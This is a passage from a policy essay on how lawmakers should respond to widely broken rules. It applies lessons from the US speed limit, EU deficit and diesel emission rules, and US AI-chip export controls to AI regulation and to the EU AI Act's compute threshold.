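Repealing an ignored rule would stop violations from spreading only if people also stopped disapproving of the conduct. In Groningen, the locked bicycles were a violation only because of a sign, so removing the sign would have made them harmless, but graffiti would have looked disrespectful even without a sign. Visible enforcement may do more than repeal. In *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order* (2013), Keizer and colleagues report that people followed norms most when they saw somebody restoring order,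 even more than when the place was already orderly. That result comes from the same team and needs similar caution. Nadler also cites the legal scholar Dan Kahan's argument that a well-publicised crackdown on tax cheating can backfire by suggesting that everyone cheats.

### Fairness to those who comply

Suppose a rule requires AI developers to make a one-time security upgrade that costs $3 million. One developer pays for it and a rival doesn't. If the rival isn't penalized, it has $3 million more to spend on chips or staff. The developer that complied has a fair complaint, and in a competitive industry it may conclude that it cannot afford to comply with the next rule.

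This is a good reason for lawmakers to act, but a poor reason to drop the requirement. If they drop it, the rival keeps the $3 million for good, while the other developer has paid for an upgrade that the law no longer requires. If they enforce it a year late, the rival also pays for the upgrade and gains only a year's interest on the money, which is $150,000 at 5%. A penalty of at least that amount would remove the advantage.

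The comparison changes if compliance costs money every year. A developer that spends $1 million a year on a pointless report while its rivals ignore the rule would have good reason to prefer repeal. Repeal would end the unfairness from then on, but the rivals would keep what they had already saved. Lawmakers could correct that by dropping the future duty while still penalising past violations. In *Defrenne*, the EU's Court of Justice did almost the reverse, upholding the duty of equal pay but letting employers keep much of what they had saved by ignoring it.

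Companies that comply with disclosure rules can also lose privacy. The Midas Project, for example, based its case against OpenAI largely on the company's own documents. A regulator that investigates only what companies disclose will penalise openness, so to be fair, it must also look at the companies that published nothing.

### What a weakly enforced rule can still do

A rule may influence people even when authorities seldom punish violations. Nadler describes legal scholar Richard McAdams's account of smoking bans, in which smokers refrained because they expected people nearby to object. On this account, the state had to do little because the bans had made bystanders more confident that others shared their disapproval. Some evidence also suggests that illegality itself affects moral judgement. Kara-Yakoubian's *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* describes experiments in which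 people thought worse of someone for the same act if it was illegal.

Rules can also help people coordinate. McAdams and Nadler argue in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* that a law can make one course of action stand out, so that people take it because they expect others to. Local Law 144 could work this way for employers and software vendors that want to run a bias audit but have no agreed measure. Even without inspections, the law gives them one, the impact ratio.

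In *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?*, Funk (2007) studied Swiss cantons that had made voting compulsory but fined non-voters only about a dollar. Turnout fell significantly when cantons abolished the duty, though the fine can hardly have been the main reason people had voted. Funk concluded that the law had worked largely by expressing that voting was a civic duty.

This finding is a reason not to repeal a rule just because its penalties are trivial, but it has limits. Turnout may have fallen partly because citizens took the repeal to mean that voting no longer mattered much, and not only because the rule was gone. The study also doesn't show that a new rule with a token fine would raise compliance. Many Swiss citizens already believed in a duty to vote, whereas an AI company may feel no comparable duty to publish a summary of its training data. Nadler (2017) argues that how people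 respond to law depends partly on the groups they are committed to. A weakly enforced safety rule could therefore still influence a company if engineers and their colleagues respect it, but probably not if they regard it as paperwork.

A rule also loses influence when people can see others breaking it. Keizer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a sign against littering works better in a clean place than in a littered one. They later concluded that prohibition signs can worsen the effect of visible violations, though *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* cites a very similar study that found no such effect. If the earlier, weaker finding holds, a public list of 30 companies without training summaries could weaken the duty to publish them unless the regulator also shows that it is acting on the list.

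Even a rule that has no influence on behaviour now can be useful later, as the long-dormant civil-rights laws in *Thompson* were. An AI regulator that lacks staff today may have them in three years, and if the rule is still in force, the regulator can enforce it without waiting for a new statute. Keeping the rule also gives employees a definite violation to report. These advantages are largest for rules against rare but severe harms, where one successful case could matter a great deal, and small for rules that require routine filings nobody reads.

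### When companies expect the rule to change

If lawmakers relax rules because many companies break them, companies have a reason to break them. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, in which protection from the consequences of an action makes people more willing to take it.

Return to the $3 million security upgrade. A developer can pay for it now or violate the rule for a year and see whether lawmakers drop it. Let F be the expected fine for that year, K the cost of the upgrade, and q the probability that lawmakers drop the rule before the year ends. If the rule survives, the developer will have to pay for the upgrade after all. The expected cost of waiting is

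F + (1 − q) × K

Complying now costs K, so waiting is cheaper whenever F is less than q × K. With an expected fine of $600,000, a developer that is sure the rule will survive expects to pay $3.6 million by waiting, so it is better off complying. If it thinks there is an even chance of repeal, the expected cost of waiting falls to $2.1 million, which is less than the cost of complying. The fine therefore deters violations only when companies are confident enough that the rule will last. Even if a fine of $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, were certain, it would deter only developers that put the chance of repeal below one third.

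The expectation of repeal can also be self-fulfilling. Each company that waits to comply raises the violation rate, and if lawmakers treat that rate as a reason for repeal, the other companies have more reason to wait. This resembles the earlier tipping example, except that the violators change lawmakers' minds instead of overwhelming the regulator. The problem could be worse in AI than in most fields because a rule may cover very few companies. If it covers only five frontier developers, each one's decision moves the compliance rate by 20 percentage points, whereas one taxpayer has no noticeable effect on the national rate of tax evasion.

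The nearest evidence comes from tax amnesties, in which a government lets people pay overdue tax with reduced penalties or none. People who expect another amnesty have less reason to pay on time. Alm, McKee and Beck (1990), in *Amazing Grace*, found that participants in a laboratory tax game complied less after an amnesty unless tougher enforcement followed it. Luitel and Sobel (2007), in *The Revenue Impact of Repeated Tax Amnesties*, found that American states that repeated amnesties raised less from the later ones than from the first, and also lost ordinary revenue. But Alm and Beck (1993) found that Colorado's single amnesty in 1985 had no lasting effect on tax collections.

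These results fit the moral-hazard account, in which people learn from repeated amnesties to wait for the next one, but they don't establish it. A second amnesty would also raise less if the first had already brought in the people most willing to settle. States tend to hold amnesties when they are short of money, so low revenue may be a cause of repeated amnesties as well as a result. And a tax amnesty forgives past violations but keeps the tax, while revising a rule changes what people must do in future. That could create a stronger incentive to wait, because violators would never have to comply with the original rule.

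Moral hazard is no reason to keep a rule that companies cannot obey, since they did not choose to violate it and a promise never to revise it would not change their behaviour. For other rules, lawmakers can reduce the incentive to violate a rule in the hope that it will be revised. They can do this by saying they will judge the rule on its costs and benefits, whatever the violation rate, and by keeping penalties for violations committed before any change. The penalties have to be large enough to make waiting for repeal unattractive. In the example, a developer that sees an even chance of repeal will comply only if it expects to pay more than $1.5 million in penalties for waiting a year.

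## What happened when other rules were revised after widespread violation

A developer that delays compliance in the hope of repeal is betting that lawmakers will respond to mass violation by dropping the rule. Outside AI, governments have responded in different ways. The United States raised and then abolished a national speed limit that most drivers on its fastest roads ignored. EU governments repeatedly rewrote their budget rules. European regulators let diesel cars exceed a pollution limit but began to test them on real roads. American officials tightened their export controls when a chip designer found a way around the existing ones.

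### The American 55 mph speed limit

In January 1974, during the Arab oil embargo, a new federal law required every state to lower its maximum speed limit to 55 mph or lose highway money. Most states had allowed between 65 and 75 mph on rural interstates. Congress wanted to save fuel, but road deaths also fell, from 54,052 in 1973 to 45,196 in 1974. Part of the fall came from people driving less, but safety experts credited most of it to the new limit, and Congress made the limit permanent at the end of the year. A 1978 law also tied highway funding to drivers' compliance. By the 1980s, a state could lose up to 10% of certain highway funds if more than half of its drivers on 55 mph roads exceeded the limit.

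On rural interstates, 69% of drivers exceeded the 55 mph speed limit in 1976 and 76% did in 1986. Most violations were modest, since only 18% of drivers on those roads went faster than 65 mph in 1986. Compliance was better on smaller roads.

Drivers broke the 55 mph limit for several reasons. *Speed Limit 55* (1977), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reported that speeds rose once the public felt that the energy crisis had eased. Police had only one patrol officer for every 190 miles of road with the limit. By 1982 several states had weakened their penalties, according to the Transportation Research Board, and Montana and Nevada eventually fined drivers only $5 for going 65 mph. Many people evidently broke the limit even though they wanted to keep it. In a 1986 poll cited by Segal (1987), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, 66% favoured the limit but only 17% said they obeyed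 it all the time.

The threat of losing money also gave states a reason to improve their figures without slowing anyone down. Segal mentions allegations that some states measured speeds on steep uphill stretches or near visible police cars. GAO's *Highway Safety* (1988) found that federal guidelines let states with poor results draw a new sample of roads in the hope of replacing the sites where drivers sped. Twelve states faced sanctions in the programme's first decade. Arizona was the first to lose any funds, and learned in 1987 that it would forfeit $510,000.

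A serious argument for a higher limit on some roads compared travel time with lives saved and did not depend on the number of violators. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1984 that the limit was saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year and adding about a billion hours a year to drivers' travel time. That is about 40 years of travel time for each life saved, roughly as long as the average crash victim would otherwise have lived. On rural interstates, which were already the safest roads, the added travel time per life saved was about four times as high. The panel recommended keeping the limit on almost all other roads and left the decision on rural interstates to Congress.

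In April 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on those interstates, and 38 states did so by the end of the year. Congress abolished the national limit in December 1995. The 1987 change improved reported compliance even if nobody drove differently, because states no longer had to monitor roads with a 65 mph limit, which were the roads where people drove fastest.

Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009), in *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit*, attributed 12,545 deaths (95% confidence interval 8,739 to 16,352) between 1995 and 2005 to the higher limits. They found that deaths rose by 9.1% on rural interstates and 3.2% on all roads combined.

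*The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (Farmer, 2019), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered a longer period. Farmer modelled each state's death rate per mile travelled from 1993 to 2017, allowing for unemployment, the share of young drivers, seat-belt use and the general downward trend. Each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit was associated with an 8.5% higher death rate on interstates and freeways and a 2.8% higher rate on other roads. Farmer estimated that 36,760 fewer people would have died if maximum limits had stayed at their 1993 levels. His yearly figures for 1995 to 2005 add up to about 15,700, which is within Friedman and colleagues' range.

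Farmer's total is less certain than it looks, because nearly two thirds of the extra deaths occurred on roads other than interstates and freeways, where the link with a state's maximum limit was much weaker. He also lacked consistent data on road improvements and safety campaigns. Some earlier researchers doubted that higher limits did lasting harm. Chang, Carter and Chen concluded in 1991 that the increase in deaths after 1987 disappeared within a year, as drivers adjusted. Lave and Elias argued in 1994 that higher interstate limits freed police to patrol more dangerous roads, which cut the overall risk of death by 3 to 5%. Farmer cites the reply that rural interstates account for so few deaths that an increase there would hardly show in a national total. The longer studies point fairly consistently to added deaths, but Maryland Matters' *Tracking the Cost in Lives of Higher Speed Limits*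 reports that the extra deaths on interstates and freeways came to about a tenth of what federal officials and some safety advocates had predicted in 1995.

This doesn't prove that repeal was wrong, because drivers also gained time. Driving at 70 mph instead of 65 saves 6.6 minutes every 100 miles if traffic allows. But Congress could not learn from the violation rate whether that was worth the lives lost. This is a reason not to judge revisions to AI rules by compliance. Raising the speed limit brought many drivers into compliance while the harm that the limit was meant to prevent increased.

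### Limits set by what most drivers do

American traffic engineers have long had a routine method for basing speed limits on how fast people drive. They measure free-flowing traffic on a road and find the 85th-percentile speed, which 85% of vehicles do not exceed. For many years the national manual advised them to set the limit within 5 mph of that speed. A limit set at exactly that speed leaves 15% of drivers in violation, however fast the traffic moves.

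The method assumes that most drivers choose a reasonable speed for the road. Research on rural highways in the late 1950s supported it, finding that drivers who went much faster or slower than the rest had more crashes. In 2017, the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed the practice and found no strong evidence that the 85th-percentile speed is the safest one on every type of road.

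The agency also described how the method can raise both speeds and limits repeatedly. If people drive faster after a limit goes up, the 85th-percentile speed rises, and the next survey supports another increase. Texas raised the limit on one stretch of State Highway 130 from 70 to 75 mph in 2011 and to 80 mph a year later. The toll section of the highway has a limit of 85 mph, the highest in the country.

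How far the cycle goes depends on how strongly drivers respond. Suppose the 85th-percentile speed on a road is 70 mph when the limit is 60 mph, so that the gap g is 10 mph. Suppose also that each extra 1 mph on the limit raises the 85th-percentile speed by r mph. If engineers keep moving the limit up to the latest 85th-percentile speed, the limit rises in total by

g ÷ (1 − r)

If each increase in the speed limit is 0.6 times the previous one (r = 0.6), a limit of 60 mph rises to 70, 76 and about 80, and eventually settles at 85. If r is 0.1, the limit rises to 70 and settles near 71. If r is 1 or more, the limit keeps rising.

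Researchers disagree about how much drivers speed up when a limit is raised. When Utah raised the limit on some rural interstates from 75 to 80 mph, average car speeds there rose by 3.1 mph, or about 0.6 mph for each 1 mph added to the limit. Speeds also rose by 2.6 mph at nearby places where the limit had not changed, perhaps because drivers had grown used to going faster. Avelar's *Speed* describes three urban freeways in Texas where the limit went from 55 to 70 mph. Within a year, the share of cars travelling above 70 mph rose from 15% to 50%.

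By contrast, a study by the FHWA, the federal highway agency, found that speeds changed little when authorities raised or lowered posted limits. Violations fell where limits went up, but only because the new limits made some formerly illegal speeds legal. The study did not have enough evidence to conclude that crashes had changed. Road type may explain part of the disagreement, since a driver on an open interstate can adjust more freely to a new limit than one on a busy street.

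Speeds can also rise while a limit stays the same. *Traffic speeds on interstates and freeways 10 years after repeal* (Retting and Teoh, 2008) compared speeds in 1996 and 2006. On rural interstates with unchanged limits, the share of cars exceeding 80 mph tripled. Speeds generally fell where Montana and Texas had lowered limits, so the increases were reversible.

The highway agency has since narrowed the practice. FHWA (2023) advises engineers not to rely on the 85th-percentile speed alone on urban and suburban main roads or rural main streets, where they must also consider pedestrians and cyclists. It kept the 5 mph guidance for freeways and rural highways when no other factor calls for a different limit. The agency says no rule ever required engineers to use the 85th percentile. It also recommends checking the median speed, because limits below the median tend to produce excessive violations.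 Where traffic moves much faster than the limit, it suggests authorities consider changing the road itself.

An AI regulator would copy the older method of setting speed limits if it required only the safeguards that most developers already use. The result could be worse than on the roads, because a handful of AI developers could lower the standard that applies to all of them by weakening their safeguards, whereas millions of drivers do not plan together to raise the 85th-percentile speed.

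### The EU's 3% deficit rule

When EU governments planned the euro in the 1990s, they agreed to keep their annual budget deficits within 3% of GDP (a country's yearly output) and their public debt below 60%. Heavy borrowing by one country could harm the others sharing its currency. The Commission monitors budgets and recommends action, but national ministers in the Council take the main decisions, so the governments bound by the rule also enforce it.

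France and Germany both ran deficits of about 4% of GDP in 2003. An economic slump had cut their tax revenue, and the rule made little allowance for this, so a country that obeyed it might have had to cut spending or raise taxes during the downturn. After both countries missed deadlines for correcting their deficits, the Commission asked the Council to give them formal notice, a step towards sanctions. The Council voted on this on 25 November 2003 but did not reach the necessary majority. It then adopted "conclusions" that suspended the two procedures as long as France and Germany kept promises they had made themselves.

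The Commission sued. In *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), the European Court of Justice refused to review the failed vote, because a vote without a majority is not a decision that can be challenged. The court accepted that a procedure may stall in practice when ministers cannot agree. But it annulled the Council's conclusions, because EU law listed the only situations in which the Council could suspend a procedure, and this was not one of them. The Council had also changed its earlier recommendations to the two countries without a new proposal from the Commission. Ministers therefore could not replace the rule with a softer arrangement of their own, even if their disagreement left it unenforced.

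Governments formally changed the rule in 2005. They put more weight on a budget balance adjusted for the economic cycle, so that a recession alone would not make a country look irresponsible, and allowed more time for corrections. In 2011, after the financial crisis, they added a limit on the growth of public spending and a precise target for reducing debt. A further reform, which entered into force in April 2024 and has applied since 2025, sets a spending path for each country.

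The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* follows compliance through these changes by comparing budgets with the main numbers in the rules, ignoring the many legal exceptions. It counts a country as meeting the deficit rule if its deficit is at most 3% of GDP, or up to 3.5% for a single year. Across the four main rules, countries complied in just over half of cases from 1998 to 2021. This figure includes hypothetical scores for years before a rule existed or a country had joined the EU.

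High compliance after the 2005 reform is weak evidence that it worked. More than 80% of countries met the deficit and debt rules in 2007, but Europe was then in a boom, which raises tax revenue and shrinks deficits without any effort by governments. Far fewer countries met the rules that adjust for the boom, and the financial crisis soon showed how little governments had saved. Differences between countries also lasted, with low-debt countries complying in 67% of cases and those with very high debt in 33%. The rule's failure to allow for recessions can explain why many countries broke it in bad years, but not why some also broke it in good years.

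The 2011 reform let countries miss their targets for adjusting budgets and spending by up to 0.5% of GDP and still count as broadly compliant. In the following years, the average shortfall moved towards 0.5%, which suggests that governments treated the tolerance as part of their allowance.

Compliance before and after the 2024 reform is harder to compare because the tests changed. Under the old debt test, a country with a debt of 140% of GDP had to remove about a twentieth of the excess over 60% each year, or around four percentage points. From 2025 it passes if its debt falls by one point. If its debt fell by two points a year under both tests, it would go from violation to compliance without doing anything new.

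Early judgements of the new system differ. Agence Europe's *‘European Fiscal Board’ foresees “difficult” start to revised Stability Pact* reports that in October 2024 the board's chairman pointed to the high public spending with which governments entered the system. By March 2026, according to Agence Europe, the board was complaining that the Commission applied the revised rules too mechanically and paid too little attention to other economic factors. After two decades of adding flexibility, regulators still had not settled how much judgement to use.

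An AI regulator that depended on the goodwill of the largest developers could become unwilling to enforce rules against them, as happened with France and Germany. Redrafting can fix a requirement that makes no sense in some circumstances, as the 2005 reform tried to do, but it does much less about an enforcer unwilling to act against powerful members of the group it supervises. The tolerance of 0.5% also suggests that if an AI regulator publicly excuses reports filed up to ten days late, it should expect many to arrive on the tenth day.

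### EU limits on diesel emissions

The EU's Euro 6 standard limits the nitrogen oxides from a diesel car to 80 milligrams per kilometre. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. The limit applied to new models from September 2014 and to all new cars a year later. Manufacturers had to show that a car met the limit in a laboratory test, which ran the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds.

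The same cars polluted far more on the road. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published road tests of 15 modern diesel cars and found that they emitted on average about seven times the Euro 6 limit, or about 560 milligrams per kilometre. Results varied widely between cars, and the best came close to the limit or met it, so the limit was technically achievable.

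The high emissions on the road came from fraud, disputed readings of the law and a test that was easy to satisfy. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars contained software that reduced emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. Other manufacturers tuned their cars to the narrow conditions of the test, or turned pollution controls down in cold weather and relied on a legal exception for protecting the engine. Companies could argue for years that the exception covered them, before the Court of Justice read it narrowly in 2020.

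The Commission responded by adding a road test with portable measuring equipment. It also introduced a "conformity factor", a number by which a car could exceed the limit in that test:

permitted road emissions = conformity factor × 80 mg/km

The factor for new models was 2.1 from September 2017, which allowed 168 milligrams. It fell to 1.5 in January 2020, which allowed 120 milligrams. The Commission justified the lasting part of the allowance as a margin for measurement error in portable equipment. The larger initial factor gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars.

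Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factor in court, and in December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled for them. It held that the Commission had no power to change the limit of 80 milligrams through a technical measure, because the limit was an essential part of legislation passed by the European Parliament and the Council. The court let the factor stand for up to a year so that lawmakers could replace it. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and in January 2022 the Court of Justice set the ruling aside. It held that the cities had no standing to sue because the factor did not directly affect their legal position. It did not decide whether the Commission had the power to relax the limit.

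Diesel cars approved under the road test emitted much less in ordinary driving than the first Euro 6 models, and many stayed below 80 milligrams. By 2023 the Commission had cut the permitted excess for new models to 10%.

The 168 milligrams that the Commission allowed was more than double the legal limit but 70% below the 560 milligrams that cars had actually been emitting, so whether it relaxed the rule depends on the comparison. The Commission obtained the 70% cut by measuring emissions on the road, where they did harm. It might have obtained a larger cut with a smaller factor, since some cars could already emit less than 168 milligrams.

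AI regulation has a similar weakness wherever a developer can prepare for a known evaluation. If models pass a safety test but cause the harm in ordinary use, a better test is likely to achieve more than a lower pass mark. It may then be reasonable to grant a temporary allowance to get the better test adopted, provided that the allowance shrinks on fixed dates. The AI Act expressly lets the Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so a delegated act changing it would have a stronger legal basis than the conformity factor did. But members of the public who thought a new threshold was too lax might find, as the three cities did, that they could not challenge it directly in the EU's courts.

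### American export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow China's development of military technology. Companies needed a licence, which they could expect the department to refuse, to export a chip that had both a processing performance of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials calculated performance by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip could perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992.

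The rule covered only chips that reached both figures, so Nvidia needed to lower only one. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified its more powerful H100 in the same way and sold it as the H800. Nvidia avoided the rule lawfully and openly.

The H800 chip's slower connections mattered less than officials had hoped. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, and its engineers designed the training process to work around the limited data transfer.

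The department tightened the rule in October 2023. It dropped the condition on data transfer, so a score of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under control. The rule now covered the A800 and H800. The department also added lower thresholds for chips with high performance per square millimetre. Without these, a seller could have offered many small chips, each scoring just below 4,800, for customers to combine.

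Nvidia then designed another chip to fall just below a threshold, the H20, which scored 2,368 when one of the new thresholds was 2,400. This score was roughly 85% lower than that of the H800, which had kept the full calculating speed of the H100 and scored about 15,800. But Nvidia gave the H20 very fast memory, which the thresholds did not count. The chip was therefore poor for training large models but quite good at running them, a use that became more important as developers built models that reason at length before they answer.

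The US government later tightened its controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. In August officials agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. It attached conditions such as independent testing and a cap on the volume sold. The H200 scores more than three times the original threshold of 4,800. Officials who favoured these sales argued mostly that China's developers should remain dependent on American technology, and did not argue that avoidance had shown the controls to be too strict.

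Lawmakers can learn from this kind of avoidance where a rule's boundary differs from its purpose. When a product falls just below a threshold and still does what the rule was meant to prevent, the natural correction is to measure something closer to the danger. The chip controls also show that this correction has limits, because designers can optimise whatever the new measure leaves out. Developers are likely to respond the same way to AI rules based on a single number, so a regulator that uses one should expect to revise it more than once.

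### Comparing the four cases

| Rule | What happened under it | How authorities changed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 55 mph limit | Most drivers on the fastest roads broke it | They raised it in 1987 and abolished it in 1995 | Shorter journeys, higher speeds on many roads and probably thousands of extra deaths |
| EU 3% deficit rule | France and Germany exceeded it, and ministers would not act | They revised the budget rules in 2005, 2011 and 2024 | Compliance rose and fell with the economy and stayed low in heavily indebted countries |
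| EU diesel limit | Cars passed in the laboratory but emitted about seven times the limit on the road | They added a road test and a temporary allowance | New cars became much cleaner |
| US chip controls | Nvidia lawfully redesigned its chips to stay outside them | They tightened the thresholds in 2023 and later eased some licensing | The next chip made for China was far weaker at calculation but good at running models |

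Four cases cannot give a success rate for relaxing, redesigning or tightening a rule. They are well known partly because each change led to a dispute. A rule that officials enforced until people obeyed, or that lawmakers relaxed without any harm, would attract less attention. The outcomes, which include road deaths, budget deficits and chip speeds, also have no common scale. In every case, other things changed at the same time: cars became safer, economies went through booms and slumps, the Volkswagen scandal damaged demand for diesel cars, and China invested heavily in its own chips.

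## Compute thresholds that more and more models cross

Crossing the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers additional obligations but doesn't violate the Act. Dozens of models are now above the threshold, which may still give the European Commission a reason to move it. Whether to raise or lower it depends on what the threshold is for.

### What would break the law

A developer whose model passes the threshold breaks the law only if it fails to notify the Commission in time or neglects the duties that follow. It may not owe those further duties, because the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut under Article 52. The strongest case for rebuttal would be a model that used its compute inefficiently and performs far below the leading ones.

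The two-week notification period can begin when a provider learns that its model will cross the threshold, and that moment is hard to identify. To find it, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides a model's development into six stages. Three to twelve months before training, a developer is still planning its infrastructure and can only guess at the total compute. In the last two weeks before training, it has settled the design and committed the chips, so it can estimate the total with confidence. Erben and colleagues favour notification at this point. Training typically takes two to six months, so on their reading a provider that waited until training ended would notify very late. But early notification makes the presumption harder to rebut, because the provider has no finished model to test and can only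 compare its design with existing models.

Close to the threshold, an honest provider could also get the number wrong. Besides the 6 × N × D rule, engineers can estimate training compute from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve, usually between 20% and 60%. Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, perform 1.04 × 10^25 operations. At 35% they perform 9.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, so the provider does not have to notify.

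Erben and colleagues suggest that providers report both estimates. The two usually agree but can differ by a factor of two, so the authors would count only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of noncompliance. A provider whose training run came to 1.8 × 10^25 could therefore report half as much without attracting attention. It could also hide an entire run. A regulator might detect this from a model that performs suspiciously well for its reported compute, from a whistleblower, or from cloud companies' records. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so getting those records would often require foreign cooperation.

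Outside counts of models above 10^25 FLOP can provide a rough denominator for a noncompliance rate. Only the Commission can find the numerator, which is the number of models that providers should have notified it about but did not.

### Current counts and forecasts

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, lists 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. The list covers models up to mid-2025. Another 22 models probably fall below the threshold, but Epoch's researchers could not rule them out.

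Few developers publish their training compute, so these figures are uncertain. Epoch labels nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. For many models, researchers estimated compute from scores on standard tests. When they tried this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figure for both Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5 is exactly 10^25, and the Act's presumption applies only above that.

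Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will cross different thresholds by the end of 2028. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when roughly 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

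| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

More new models cross a fixed threshold each year than the year before. The medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would rise as that run grew, so it would catch 14 to 16 new models every year.

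Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. This is a weak test, because they had built the method on data from those years. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, and Epoch counted 24, but they had taken the size of that year's largest model from the data. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 is close to that projection, but both rely on the same Epoch database, so they could share its errors.

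The number of models subject to duties in the EU could be higher or lower than these totals. Some developers don't offer their models in the EU, and Epoch's database omits models that attracted little notice. Neither forecast includes companies that substantially modify someone else's model, though these companies may take on duties of their own.

### Whether to raise the threshold or lower it

Under *Article 51(3)* in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them "to reflect the state of the art". The paragraph doesn't refer to the number of models above the threshold or how well their providers comply. Its two examples of relevant developments are algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold because it brings 10^25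 FLOP within reach of more developers, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it because they let a smaller training run produce an equally capable model.

Suppose lawmakers want the threshold to stay the same distance behind the largest models. If the compute of those models grows g-fold a year, then after t years a threshold T has to become

T × g^t

If lawmakers instead want it to keep catching models with a given level of capability, and the compute needed for that capability falls a-fold a year, the threshold has to become

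T ÷ a^t

Erben and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows four- to five-fold a year. To keep up with three years of growth at 4.5-fold, the threshold would have to rise about 91-fold, to 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A common estimate has been that the compute required for a given capability falls threefold each year. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the requirement had halved roughly every eight months. To keep covering the same capability at that rate, the threshold would have to fall 27-fold in three years, to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

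More recent estimates widen the gap between the two results further. Epoch AI now estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, researcher Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

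| What the threshold should track | Annual rate | Change over three years | New threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the largest models, earlier rate | 4.5-fold growth | Up 91-fold | 9.1 × 10^26 |
| Distance from the largest models, latest rate | 5-fold growth (4 to 6) | Up 125-fold (64 to 216) | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| A given capability, earlier rate | 3-fold fall | Down 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 |
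| A given capability, latest rate | 10-fold fall (2 to 50) | Down 1,000-fold (8 to 125,000) | 10^22 |

Negotiators agreed on the threshold three years ago, so the calculation applies today. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would be a tenth of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The systemic-risk class would then include practically every general-purpose model, and the distinction between the two sets of duties would disappear.

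The tenfold rate is very uncertain, and Ho says his guess might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60-fold. Researchers have few models to compare and often don't know how much compute those models used. They also disagree about what they are measuring. Much of the saving may come from better training data, including text written by larger models. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from with about 3% of the training compute. Some savings also depend on scale. In one experiment Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the pattern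 holds, a rate measured on large training runs will overstate how much small ones have gained.

The growth of the largest models is also less certain than the trend suggests. Epoch estimates that the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that the largest known training run to date, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. That is a tenfold increase, whereas three years at the latest rate would produce a 125-fold one. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing their compute, or growth may have slowed. Some have released new flagships that used less compute than their predecessors. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on improving a smaller model after its initial training. In 2023 the threshold was a fifth of the largest known run. Restoring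 that ratio today would put it at 10^26 FLOP, while raising it in line with the trend would put it more than ten times higher.

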